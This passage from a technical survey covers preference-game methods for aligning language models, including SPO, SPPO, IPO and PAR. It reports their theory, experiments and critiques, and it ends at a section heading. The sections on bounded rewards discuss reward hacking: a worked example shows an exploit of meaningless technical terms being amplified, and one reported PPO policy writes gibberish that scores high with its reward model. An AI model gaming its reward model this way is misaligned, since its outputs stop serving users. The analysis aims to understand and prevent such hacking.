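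Zhou and colleagues focus on incomplete optimization. Many of these algorithms define each new policy as the one that minimizes a loss function, but in practice a developer has the compute for only a few gradient steps toward it. The next update starts from this inexact policy, and errors can accumulate. EGPO avoids this problem by making each update a single gradient step on a loss, but it does not remove the mismatch between a tabular policy and a neural network.

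Sampling introduces a different error, because win probabilities estimated from a few of the opponent's responses are noisy. Zhou and colleagues prove that with this noise, EGPO keeps its linear rate but stops improving at some distance from the equilibrium. Their bound on this distance is proportional to the noise variance divided by ητ², where η is the step size and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Halving the penalty at a fixed step size therefore quadruples the bound. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to the unpenalized equilibrium but makes the target harder to reach with noisy estimates.

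A sample estimate of an ordinary win probability is right on average, and more samples reduce its noise. Risk measures are harder to estimate because their sample estimates are usually biased. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proves that updates in its risk-sensitive games converge at a linear rate when they are exact. With sampled estimates, the policy reaches only a neighborhood of the equilibrium, and smaller steps don't remove the bias. The paper adds a second, faster process that tracks and corrects the bias.

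Developers also can't directly check how close a language model is to equilibrium, because they would have to find the opponent that beats it most often. The experiments with Nash-MD, Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL instead compared the trained model with a few other models or scored it on benchmarks. Winning more than half the time against a few models doesn't rule out another that would beat it easily. A stronger test would freeze the finished policy and train a new one to beat it. If the new policy won 60% of comparisons, the finished one would be at least 10 percentage points short of the 50% win rate that an equilibrium policy guarantees against any opponent, though failing to train a winning policy would prove little.

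## Self-play preference optimization and related regression methods

In plain self-play, the policies can cycle around the equilibrium, but their average still approaches it. SPO and SPPO, two methods developed separately in 2024, have only this weaker guarantee but are simpler to train. SPO uses win rates as rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, while SPPO replaces reinforcement learning with a regression on the policy's log-probabilities.

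### SPO: one learner instead of two

A common way to solve a two-player game is to train two learners against each other, which takes memory for both and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one learner is enough for a preference game. If two learners start from the same policy and use the same update rule, they face the same rewards by antisymmetry, so they stay identical after every update. A single learner playing against itself therefore goes through the same sequence of policies.

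The update rule has to be "no-regret", meaning that the shortfall between its average reward and the best fixed policy's shrinks to zero over time. The average of the learner's policies then approaches the equilibrium, normally at the same 1/√T rate as mirror descent, but at roughly 1/T if one policy clearly beats all the others.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, where a trajectory is the record of one episode. SPO compares each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones and uses the new trajectory's win rate as the reward, divided equally among its steps. The queue works only if every episode poses the same task. Responses to different prompts aren't comparable, so a language model would have to produce at least two responses to each prompt, as in the group methods described earlier.

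The baseline learned a scalar reward model and updated it with new comparisons throughout training. The runs differed only in where the reward came from.

SPO did best when preferences were cyclic. In one test, three groups of simulated raters each had a consistent ranking of three options, but their majority preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the equilibrium mixture almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while the reward-model policy settled on a single option. In another test, each final position of a four-legged robot lost to positions slightly further around a circle. The equilibrium spreads the final positions evenly around the circle. SPO matched this only on average, because the final position kept circling during training, as it does in plain self-play.

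SPO did less well with noisy labels. When Swamy and colleagues flipped comparisons at random, it matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages over many noisy labels while SPO uses each label as it comes. They claim in the abstract that SPO is robust to such noise, which is more than this experiment supports. They suggest that a learned preference model might remove this disadvantage.

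SPO also did better on a task that capped the reward a policy could collect in the last quarter of an episode. But the reward model in this comparison scored one step at a time, so it could not easily represent a rule about the last quarter. A scalar model that scored whole trajectories might have represented that rule.

### SPPO: turning the update into a regression

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the same multiplicative self-play update that circled in the three-response example. Taking logarithms gives

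log(π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) = η · P(y beats π_t | x) − log Z.

The left side is the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the response becomes. A program can compute it for any sampled response, and it can estimate the win probability by comparing that response with others. The difficulty is Z, which is a sum over every possible response. Wu and colleagues replace log Z with the constant η/2 and train the new policy to minimize the squared error

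[log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η · (P(y beats π_t | x) − 1/2)]².

A response that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. The target is positive if the response wins more than half and negative if it wins less than half.

The constant is exact in the limit if a coin flip decides every pair, because each response's average win probability then approaches 1/2. If the responses have a strict ranking, log Z is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is 0.54η when η = 1 but 0.99η when η = 1,000, the value used in the experiments. At η = 1,000, a response with a win probability of 0.7 has a target of 700 − 500 = +200 under the constant. Under a strict ranking, the exact target would be 700 − 993 = −293, because the exact update would give nearly all the probability to the very best responses.

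Wu and colleagues choose η/2 partly because human preferences can be intransitive. But real judges' preferences are much closer to a ranking than to coin flips, so the constant is a poor approximation at this step size. Their better argument is that at the start of a round, when the log-ratio is zero, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the gradient of log π(y | x) times (win probability − 1/2). This is a policy gradient with 1/2 as its baseline, as in Nash-MD-PG, so another constant would give the same average update over samples from π_t. The choice can matter if training uses only some of the samples, as SPPO's does in practice.

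### One round with numbers

Suppose the current policy writes five responses to a prompt. PairRM, a small model that reads both responses in a pair together, compares all ten pairs. Say each response beats the one ranked just below it with probability 0.6, the one two places below with probability 0.7, and so on. Each response's average win probability includes its 0.5 chance against itself.

| Response | Against A | B | C | D | E | Average | Target for the log-ratio |
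|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2η |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.1η |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1η |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2η |

The program could train on all five responses, but Wu and colleagues kept only those with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, here A and E, to match earlier work with pairs. They then fitted the policy to these targets over about 20,000 prompts, and the new policy wrote the responses for the next round.

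With η = 1,000, the target is for A to become e²⁰⁰ times as likely. A response of 300 tokens might start with a probability of around e⁻¹⁵⁰, so the target would put its probability above 1. The regression can't reach that, and in practice the target mainly sets the direction and strength of each update. How far the policy moves probably depends more on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

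With the same step size, the convergence theorem guarantees almost nothing. The theorem covers the average policy over many rounds, with a step size proportional to 1/√T. At η = 1,000, the proof's inequality guarantees the average policy at most a 0.05% win rate against the opponent it does worst against, while an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of comparisons against any opponent. The experiments also ran for only three rounds and evaluated individual policies instead of their average.

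### How the loss differs from DPO's

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on pairs of winning and losing responses without a separate reward model. Let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η, and b the loser's. DPO minimizes −log σ(a − b). A related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), minimizes (a − b − 1)². When the judge is certain of the winner, SPPO minimizes

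(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

DPO and IPO depend only on the difference between a and b, while SPPO also fixes where each of them should be.

| Winner's a | Loser's b | DPO loss | IPO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 4.5 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.31 | 0 | 12.5 |

In the last row, the winning response has become less likely, and neither DPO nor IPO penalizes this as long as the losing response's probability falls further. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Pal and colleagues that DPO can lower the loser's probability while barely changing the winner's.

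Another advantage of working with differences is that Z cancels exactly, because both responses answer the same prompt and share the same Z. SPPO treats each response separately, so it needs an approximate constant instead.

### Results over three rounds

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two small models now long out of date. They used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, one-third in each round, and PairRM provided all the feedback. The table gives the length-corrected win rate (%) against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with the average response length in characters in parentheses.

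| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, iterative DPO | 17.1 (1,676) | 23.8 (1,723) | 24.2 (2,028) | 22.3 (2,189) |
| Mistral, iterative IPO | 17.1 (1,676) | 23.8 (1,693) | 21.1 (2,660) | 20.1 (2,760) |
| Mistral, SPPO | 17.1 (1,676) | 24.8 (1,855) | 26.9 (2,019) | 28.5 (2,163) |
| Llama, SPPO | 22.9 (1,899) | 31.7 (1,962) | 35.2 (2,021) | 38.8 (2,066) |

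SPPO kept improving while the other two methods peaked and then declined. Wu and colleagues also say that its responses grew more moderately in length. This is true relative to IPO, but their DPO run ended at almost the same length as SPPO. The much longer DPO responses they mention, at 2,736 characters, came from a model the company Snorkel trained with three rounds of iterative DPO and the same judge.

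Snorkel's model, the best DPO model, reached 26.4%, about two points below SPPO. The best round of Wu and colleagues' own DPO run was about two points below Snorkel's, so the two DPO implementations differed by about as much as SPPO and the best DPO model did. With 805 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points.

Results on other benchmarks partly support SPPO. With SPPO, Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, rose from 12.6 to 23.3, compared with 20.7 for Snorkel's model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 41.9% before training, 42.7% after SPPO and 32.3% after DPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, its score with SPPO fell at first from 7.51 to 7.21 out of 10, then rose to 7.59 by the third round.

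PairRM itself, however, ranked IPO's final model above SPPO's. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward long responses.

### Other regressions for the same game

Several teams turned self-play into a regression at about the same time. Most of them remove Z by working with pairs.

| Method | What the policy fits | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | One response's log-ratio to its win probability minus 1/2 | Current policy |
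| Direct Nash Optimization | The gap between two responses' win probabilities, with a cross-entropy loss | Current policy |
| Online IPO | The difference between two log-ratios, with a squared loss | Current policy |
| IPO-MD | The same difference as online IPO | Mixture of current and reference policies |
| INPO | A difference between log-ratios, with an added pull toward a fixed reference policy | Current policy |

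The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, by Rosset and colleagues, differs from its theory more than the table suggests. According to Wu and colleagues, it used the ordinary DPO loss, added responses written by GPT-4 to the training data, and used GPT-4 to score the candidates. Its results therefore combine self-play with help from a much stronger model. Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO baseline is essentially the same method without GPT-4.

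Ordinary IPO trains a policy on a fixed dataset to beat a given policy. Calandriello and colleagues showed that the same loss leads to a Nash equilibrium if the current policy keeps generating the pairs. Their IPO-MD variant draws the responses from a mixture like the one in Nash-MD. INPO keeps a fixed reference policy in the objective, so its target is the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, while SPPO's reference policy changes every round.

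*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the single opponent with several. The effect depends on the payoff. If a policy's payoff is its average win probability against them, playing several opponents is the same as playing one opponent that picks among their policies at random. The multiplayer game is then a way of choosing that mixture of policies, much as fictitious play averages past policies.

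### Self-play as imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, interpret these losses as adversarial imitation learning instead of starting from a preference game. In adversarial imitation learning, a reward model learns to distinguish an expert's behavior from a learner's, while the learner is trained to make its behavior indistinguishable from the expert's. In self-play with a judge, the winning responses serve as the expert's behavior and the losing ones as the learner's. The policy's log-ratios serve as the rewards, so the reward model is implicit.

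Under this interpretation, methods differ in how they restrain the implicit reward. Iterative DPO sets no effective limit on it, while SPPO and INPO penalize its square. Expanding SPPO's loss for a single pair shows the penalty:

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = −(a − b) + a² + b² + 1/2.

The first term rewards a wide gap between winner and loser, and the squares penalize large values of either. Li and colleagues prove that with such a penalty the best implicit reward stays within fixed limits, here −1/2 and 1/2. Because a and b are log-ratios divided by η, when η = 1,000 the log-ratios themselves can range from −500 to 500, so the limits barely restrict them.

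This account also describes a training round more plainly. The policy learns to write more like the best of its own five samples and less like the worst. This description involves no opponent, although the judge still determines which sample is best.

### Which prompts help

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied the prompts instead of the loss. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a scalar reward model and treated a lower average score as a sign of a harder prompt. They then trained models with DPO on the best and worst of five responses per prompt. The table compares the hardest quarter of prompts with random samples of the same size from the rest, using length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

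| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (supervised version) | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts helped less for the first two models, and removing them from the full set slightly improved the results. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts also gave better results than training on the full set. Moving gradually from easy to hard prompts failed to fix the problem, as did finding better winning responses for the hard ones.

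The gap nearly disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capability, which is plausible because a model that rarely writes a good answer has little to learn from its best sample. But three models with different training histories aren't enough to establish a trend.

The difficulty measure is also weak in that average scores for different prompts may not be comparable, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Somewhat reassuringly, Xiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, sorted into four levels, matched theirs in more than 85% of the cases they checked.

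### Correcting an overconfident judge

SPPO takes the judge's probabilities as regression targets, so it depends on their calibration. Chen and colleagues, who found PairRM overconfident about near-identical responses, shrink its estimates according to similarity. In S-SPPO the corrected win probability is

1/2 + (1 − S) · (P − 1/2),

where P is PairRM's estimate and S is the similarity of the two responses, from 0 to 1, according to a separate embedding model. A win probability of 0.9 becomes 0.52 if the similarity is 0.95. The correction preserves antisymmetry because S is the same in both directions. A second term in the loss pushes the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart, to keep the policy from treating them as the same.

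| Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 2,163 |
| Mistral, S-SPPO | 24.3 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 2,326 |
| Llama, SPPO | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 | 2,066 |
| Llama, S-SPPO | 31.3 | 37.1 | 41.0 | 2,287 |

S-SPPO was slightly behind SPPO after the first round and about two points ahead after the third, with somewhat longer responses. On Arena-Hard, SPPO's score with Llama fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over the three rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. SPPO's 1.2-point decline is within sampling error for 500 prompts, though Chen and colleagues call it a severe collapse.

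They also tested each correction separately on Llama, with a different version of GPT-4 as the evaluator. The final win rate was 44.8% with neither correction, 46.2% with the similarity correction, 45.2% with the representation term and 47.5% with both. The 44.8% matches the result for the SPPO model that Wu and colleagues released, so Chen and colleagues apparently didn't retrain this baseline with their own code. Differences between the two teams' set-ups could explain part of the gain.

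S-SPPO also weakens the training signal when PairRM correctly distinguishes between two similar responses, such as two solutions to a math problem that differ only in the final number.

### The game, the samples and the judge

SPPO raised Mistral's length-corrected win rate by 11.4 points in three rounds. Several comparisons help to show where that gain came from.

Using PairRM to select responses can produce nearly half of SPPO's total gain without training the model. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the original Mistral model and had PairRM pick the best, the win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. The selected responses were shorter on average than the model's usual ones.

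Most of the rest came from training on the model's own judged samples, regardless of the loss. DPO and IPO each gained 6.7 points in the first round, compared with 7.7 for SPPO. Snorkel's three rounds of DPO gained 9.3 points. Iterative DPO also compares the current policy's responses with one another, so its opponent changes as the policy does, and it differs from SPPO mostly in its loss function.

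Estimating the win probability against the whole policy seems to add little. Wu and colleagues repeated SPPO with targets that used only the comparison between the selected winner and loser, which they still chose from five responses. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% when the targets used all five responses. The uncorrected win rates differed more, at 28.2% and 31.0% respectively.

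Xiao and colleagues reached 28.6% with Mistral without using a game, by running one round of DPO on about 15,000 of the easier prompts with a scalar reward model as the judge. SPPO reached about the same score after three rounds and 60,000 prompts. Their judge had 8 billion parameters, while SPPO's judge, PairRM, has 0.4 billion, so a better judge may have made up for the missing rounds. The experiments also differed in other settings, but a scalar judge and a pairwise loss were enough to produce a gain of this size.

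None of these comparisons tests whether a policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, as an equilibrium policy is supposed to. AlpacaEval 2 measures wins against only one fixed opponent. SPO's tests with cyclic preferences come closer, and the game formulation made a clear difference there, but the tasks were simulated and the researchers had built in the cycles.

The best evidence that the opponent matters for language models is the summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues. Self-play did far better than training only against the starting model, even though every policy learned from its own fresh samples. Cyclic preferences need not be the reason, because a fixed opponent that the policy nearly always beats gives it little information about how to improve, even if the judge's preferences form a perfect ranking.

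## What a bounded reward prevents

A scalar score has no upper limit, so a single large scoring error can outweigh everything else in the training objective. How much a bounded reward helps depends on the baseline, the weight of the KL penalty, and whether the penalty's reference policy stays fixed.

### When one response always wins

The best-known argument for a bounded reward comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO. They start from a general objective:

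average of Ψ(P(y beats y' | x)) − τ · KL(π, μ),

where y' comes from a fixed opponent and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ converts probabilities to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimum as ordinary RLHF and DPO. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is IPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary RLHF whose reward is the probability of beating the reference policy.

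Suppose y always beats y'. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only if the score gap is infinite. Training multiplies the odds of y over y' by exp(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With an infinite gap, this factor is infinite however large τ is, so the optimal policy never produces y'.

Under IPO, the gap stays finite. If the opponent produces both responses equally often, y has an average win probability of 3/4 and y' has 1/4, because y always beats y' and each has an even chance against itself. Training multiplies the odds of y over y' by exp(1/(2τ)). If the reference policy also splits evenly between the two, the optimal policy produces y 62% of the time with τ = 1 and 99.3% of the time with τ = 0.1.

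People rarely all prefer the same response, but datasets often record unanimous preferences because they contain only a few votes per pair. If 80% of people prefer y and a developer collects three votes, all three favor y about half the time. With one vote per pair, the observed win rate is always 0 or 1.

IPO trains on such votes directly. Each labeled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. The target for the difference in log-ratios is 1/τ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. The loss for the pair is smallest when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by 1/(2τ), so it also penalizes a policy for separating the two responses by more than that.

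Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on three options, a, b and c, where a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO learned to always choose a at every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when the penalty was strong. DPO also reduced the probability of an option that never won to zero. They left tests on language models to future work.

The argument applies less directly to RLHF with a separate reward model, because such a model usually underfits labels of 0 and 1, so its score gaps stay finite. Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting helps keep the policy near the reference, and that DPO loses this benefit by skipping the reward model. But a finite gap can still be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

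### One exploit under three rewards

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0 to a baseline response, 2 to a sound response, and 30 to an exploit, such as a meaningless string of technical terms. The starting model writes one exploit for every 10,000 sound responses.

Let β = 1 and τ = 1/4. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so with these weights a small score gap near the baseline changes the odds equally under either reward. Large gaps have very different effects:

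| Reward | Gap between exploit and sound response, divided by penalty weight | Exploit's odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | e²⁸, about 1.4 trillion |
| Win probability over the fixed baseline | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Win probability at the regularized equilibrium | 2 | 7.4 |

Against the fixed baseline, the sound response wins with probability 0.88 and the exploit with probability almost 1. The difference is 0.12, which becomes 0.48 when divided by τ.

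To find the equilibrium, assume the policy produces only these two responses. The exploit almost always beats the sound one. If the policy produces the exploit with probability p, the exploit's average win probability is 1 − p/2 and the sound response's is (1 − p)/2. The difference is 1/2 for every p, so training multiplies the odds of the exploit by e², or about 7.4.

The exploit's odds rise more here because the moving opponent undoes saturation, the flattening of the sigmoid at large score gaps. The sound response and the exploit both usually beat the baseline, so switching to the exploit adds little reward. Against a policy that mostly writes sound responses, the sound response wins only about half the time, while the exploit nearly always wins.

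The KL penalty doesn't prevent the exploit under the scalar reward because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Always producing a response that the starting model writes once in 10,000 cases incurs a penalty of log 10,000, or about 9.2. The exploit's score advantage of 28 exceeds this penalty, but its win-probability advantage of 0.48 does not.

A developer could instead raise β, but a heavier KL penalty shrinks every gap by the same proportion, while the sigmoid mainly shrinks the large ones. Keeping the exploit's factor at 1.6 would take a β of about 59. Training would then multiply the sound response's odds over the baseline response by only 1.03, compared with 7.4 at β = 1 and 4.6 with the fixed-baseline reward.

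The factor of 1.6 also depends on the baseline being weak. If the baseline scored 16, the sound response would almost always lose to it and the exploit would almost always win. The gap between their win probabilities would be close to 1, and the exploit's odds would rise by a factor of nearly e⁴, or about 55, the most that τ = 1/4 allows. Saturation thus limits how much an exploit can gain on prompts where sound responses already beat the baseline, but not on prompts where they lose to it and the exploit wins.

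### How the cap wears off

These limits assume a fixed reference policy. SPPO instead starts each round from the previous policy, so the odds can keep growing. With a step size of 4, which matches τ = 1/4, each exact round multiplies the exploit's odds over the sound response by another 7.4:

| Rounds | Exploit's odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 403 |
| 5 | about 22,000 |
| 14 | about 1.4 trillion |

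After 14 rounds, the bounded reward had the same effect as the unbounded one. *RSPO* (2025) warns that repeated SPPO rounds can take the policy far from the reference, where a small judge like PairRM may be inaccurate. It argues for adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A large step size removes the protection sooner. With SPPO's step size of 1,000, one exact round would multiply the exploit's odds by e⁵⁰⁰. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit the change, as they also do in training on scalar scores.

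A small τ has a similar effect with a fixed reference. At τ = 0.01, the fixed-baseline reward multiplies the exploit's odds by about 150,000 instead of 1.6. The policy would then produce 15 exploits for every sound response. At Pairwise-RL's weight of 0.001, the cap has no practical effect.

When IPO trains on a fixed dataset, its cap applies only to the compared responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. Azar and colleagues give an example in which the dataset compares only the first two of three possible responses. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, even one that produces the third response 99% of the time. In reinforcement learning with fresh samples, the KL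 penalty also applies to that third response.

### What the bound leaves alone

The sigmoid preserves the order of scores, so the exploit still has the highest win probability against any opponent. Bounding the reward therefore cannot correct a judge that ranks the exploit first. A program that samples 16 responses and returns the highest-rated one will return the exploit under either reward.

Azar and colleagues give an example with four options and partly cyclic preferences that seems to show IPO and DPO ranking options differently, but their explanation is doubtful. Option 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time, while option 1 beats option 2 99% of the time but usually loses to options 3 and 4. At τ = 0.1, IPO favored option 4 and DPO favored option 1. They attribute DPO's choice to option 1's lopsided win over option 2. However, a Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs preserves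 each option's average win probability, which is 0.69 for option 4 and 0.50 for option 1. DPO's exact optimum should therefore also favor option 4, so the difference probably comes from the sampled data or the training run.

Saturation also weakens the incentive for real improvements. Suppose two sound responses score 4 and 10, and the second is in fact much better. Their win probabilities against a baseline that scores 0 are 0.982 and 0.99995. With the same penalty weights as before, training multiplies the better response's odds by 1.07, compared with about 400 under the scalar reward.

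Xu and colleagues present this flattening as a defense because it shifts training toward comparisons between responses with similar scores. But the sigmoid flattens high scores whether or not the responses deserve them. A stronger baseline restores both the incentive to improve and the incentive to exploit the judge.

A tight cap can also preserve the reference policy's mistakes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that IPO's target of 1/(2τ) must be large enough to reverse any wrong preference in that policy. If the policy is 1,000 times as likely to write the worse of two responses as the better one, τ must be below about 0.072 to reverse the preference. A developer who chooses a larger τ to contain exploits would leave this error in place.

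### Sigmoid rewards in PPO

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of transforming a scalar reward model's scores. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), takes a response's score, subtracts the score of a response generated by the starting model, and applies a sigmoid. By default, it averages the result over ten responses from the starting model. The reward is therefore the response's win probability against a frozen opponent, the starting model, computed from scalar scores.

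The experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the starting model after one pass through the data, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Score standardized with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
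| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the score minus reference scores (PAR) | 70.8 | 1,207 |

The policy trained on raw scores kept getting higher scores from the reward model while its win rate fell. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote a nearly meaningless mixture of technical and cosmic vocabulary.

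Clipping also limits the reward but did no better, probably because its limits move with the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the policy finds higher-scoring responses. Rescaling between the minimum and maximum uses no sigmoid and came within four points of PAR, so most of the gain in the first pass didn't depend on the sigmoid's shape. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate fell with rescaling but stayed high with PAR.

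Subtracting a reference response's score before applying the sigmoid worked much better than applying the sigmoid to the raw score, and one reference response worked about as well as ten. Subtraction places the policy's early responses near the steepest part of the sigmoid.

With a KL weight of 0.005, the theoretical cap is exp(1/0.005), or e²⁰⁰, which is too large to explain these results. Fu and colleagues credit more stable training of PPO's value model. Their curves support this, but their theorem adds little, because with a discount factor of 0.999 it guarantees only that the quantity the value model predicts has a variance of at most one million.

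Changing the scale of the reward also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. In a separate test with raw scores, Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A fairer comparison would tune this weight separately for each reward. But scale isn't the whole explanation, since standardizing the scores failed as badly as using them raw.

In further experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness data, PAR's benefit depended on the model and the algorithm. With PPO and Gemma2-9B, the raw-score policy's win rate fell to zero while PAR remained stable. The reward in the raw-score run also collapsed, so optimization had failed and the policy was not exploiting the reward model. A bound can prevent this kind of failure without making the reward model harder to exploit.

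Raw scores and PAR gave closer results with GRPO, which has no value model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores, and it fell less with PAR, ending near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base, neither policy showed sustained hacking, and raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues take PAR's smaller benefit under GRPO as evidence for their value-model explanation. GRPO's normalization could also explain it, because it already limits outliers. In their groups of five responses, none can have an advantage above 2, however high its score.

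Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that training can be stopped over a longer period and still produce a good model. They also found that the reward model's win probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. PAR reduces the incentive to keep raising the win probability in that range, but doesn't remove it.

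### DPO, IPO and SLiC

A loss can also discourage extreme gaps without bounding the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares DPO and IPO with a third loss for labeled pairs, SLiC. Let x be the penalty weight β times the difference between the winner's and loser's log-ratios. SLiC's loss is 1 − x when x is below 1, and zero otherwise. The table shows it alongside the DPO and IPO losses described earlier.

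| x | DPO loss | IPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

DPO always favors a wider gap, though less and less strongly. SLiC stops favoring it at 1, while IPO penalizes any gap beyond 1.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each of the three losses. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. When the penalty was weak, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the data.

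IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. SLiC performed much like DPO, so removing the incentive for wider gaps was apparently not enough to prevent the decline. IPO penalizes wide gaps, which may explain the difference. But IPO also ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β, so part of its advantage may be that its models moved less from the reference model.

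The fixed dataset limits how far this applies to win-probability rewards, which usually score fresh samples. In a toy experiment that illustrates the problem, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on one labeled pair of action sequences. With all three losses, the network shifted substantial probability to sequences not in the data and made the labeled sequences less likely. Azar and colleagues had described this gap in IPO's cap.

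Fresh samples alone do not solve the problem. IPO's performance also declined in the iterative runs of Wu and colleagues. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, IPO's limit on the gap resets each round, as SPPO's does.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes the penalty instead of the reward. It argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that a large β also holds back useful changes, and it proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence grows with the ratio π(y | x) / μ(y | x), while KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm. If training raises an exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the ratio is 5,000, and the exploit adds about 4.3 to the KL divergence but 2,500 to the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared penalty can therefore restrain a rare exploit even when its score is very high.

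Neither remedy can add information that the comparisons lack. Aouad and colleagues prove that their limit on the achievable gain holds for any policy trained on a given number of comparisons, however it uses them. A bounded reward can help a policy avoid falling below that limit but cannot raise it. Their model assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, which is only loosely true of real responses. In this model, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 only about doubles it.

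## Errors in the preference model that a policy can still exploit

Bounding the reward doesn't correct the judge's ranking, so a response that wrongly wins every comparison still earns the most that any response can.

In the preference game, an error can decide the outcome even if it gives a response only a small advantage, as long as that advantage is consistent. Suppose a judge gives an exploit a 51% chance against every other response, although people would prefer it only 10% of the time. Under this judge the exploit is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always produces it.

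A judge makes more of these errors when it can learn less from its labels and when the policy's responses differ more from the labeled ones. A pairwise judge can be worse off than a scalar one in both respects.

### Learning each pair separately

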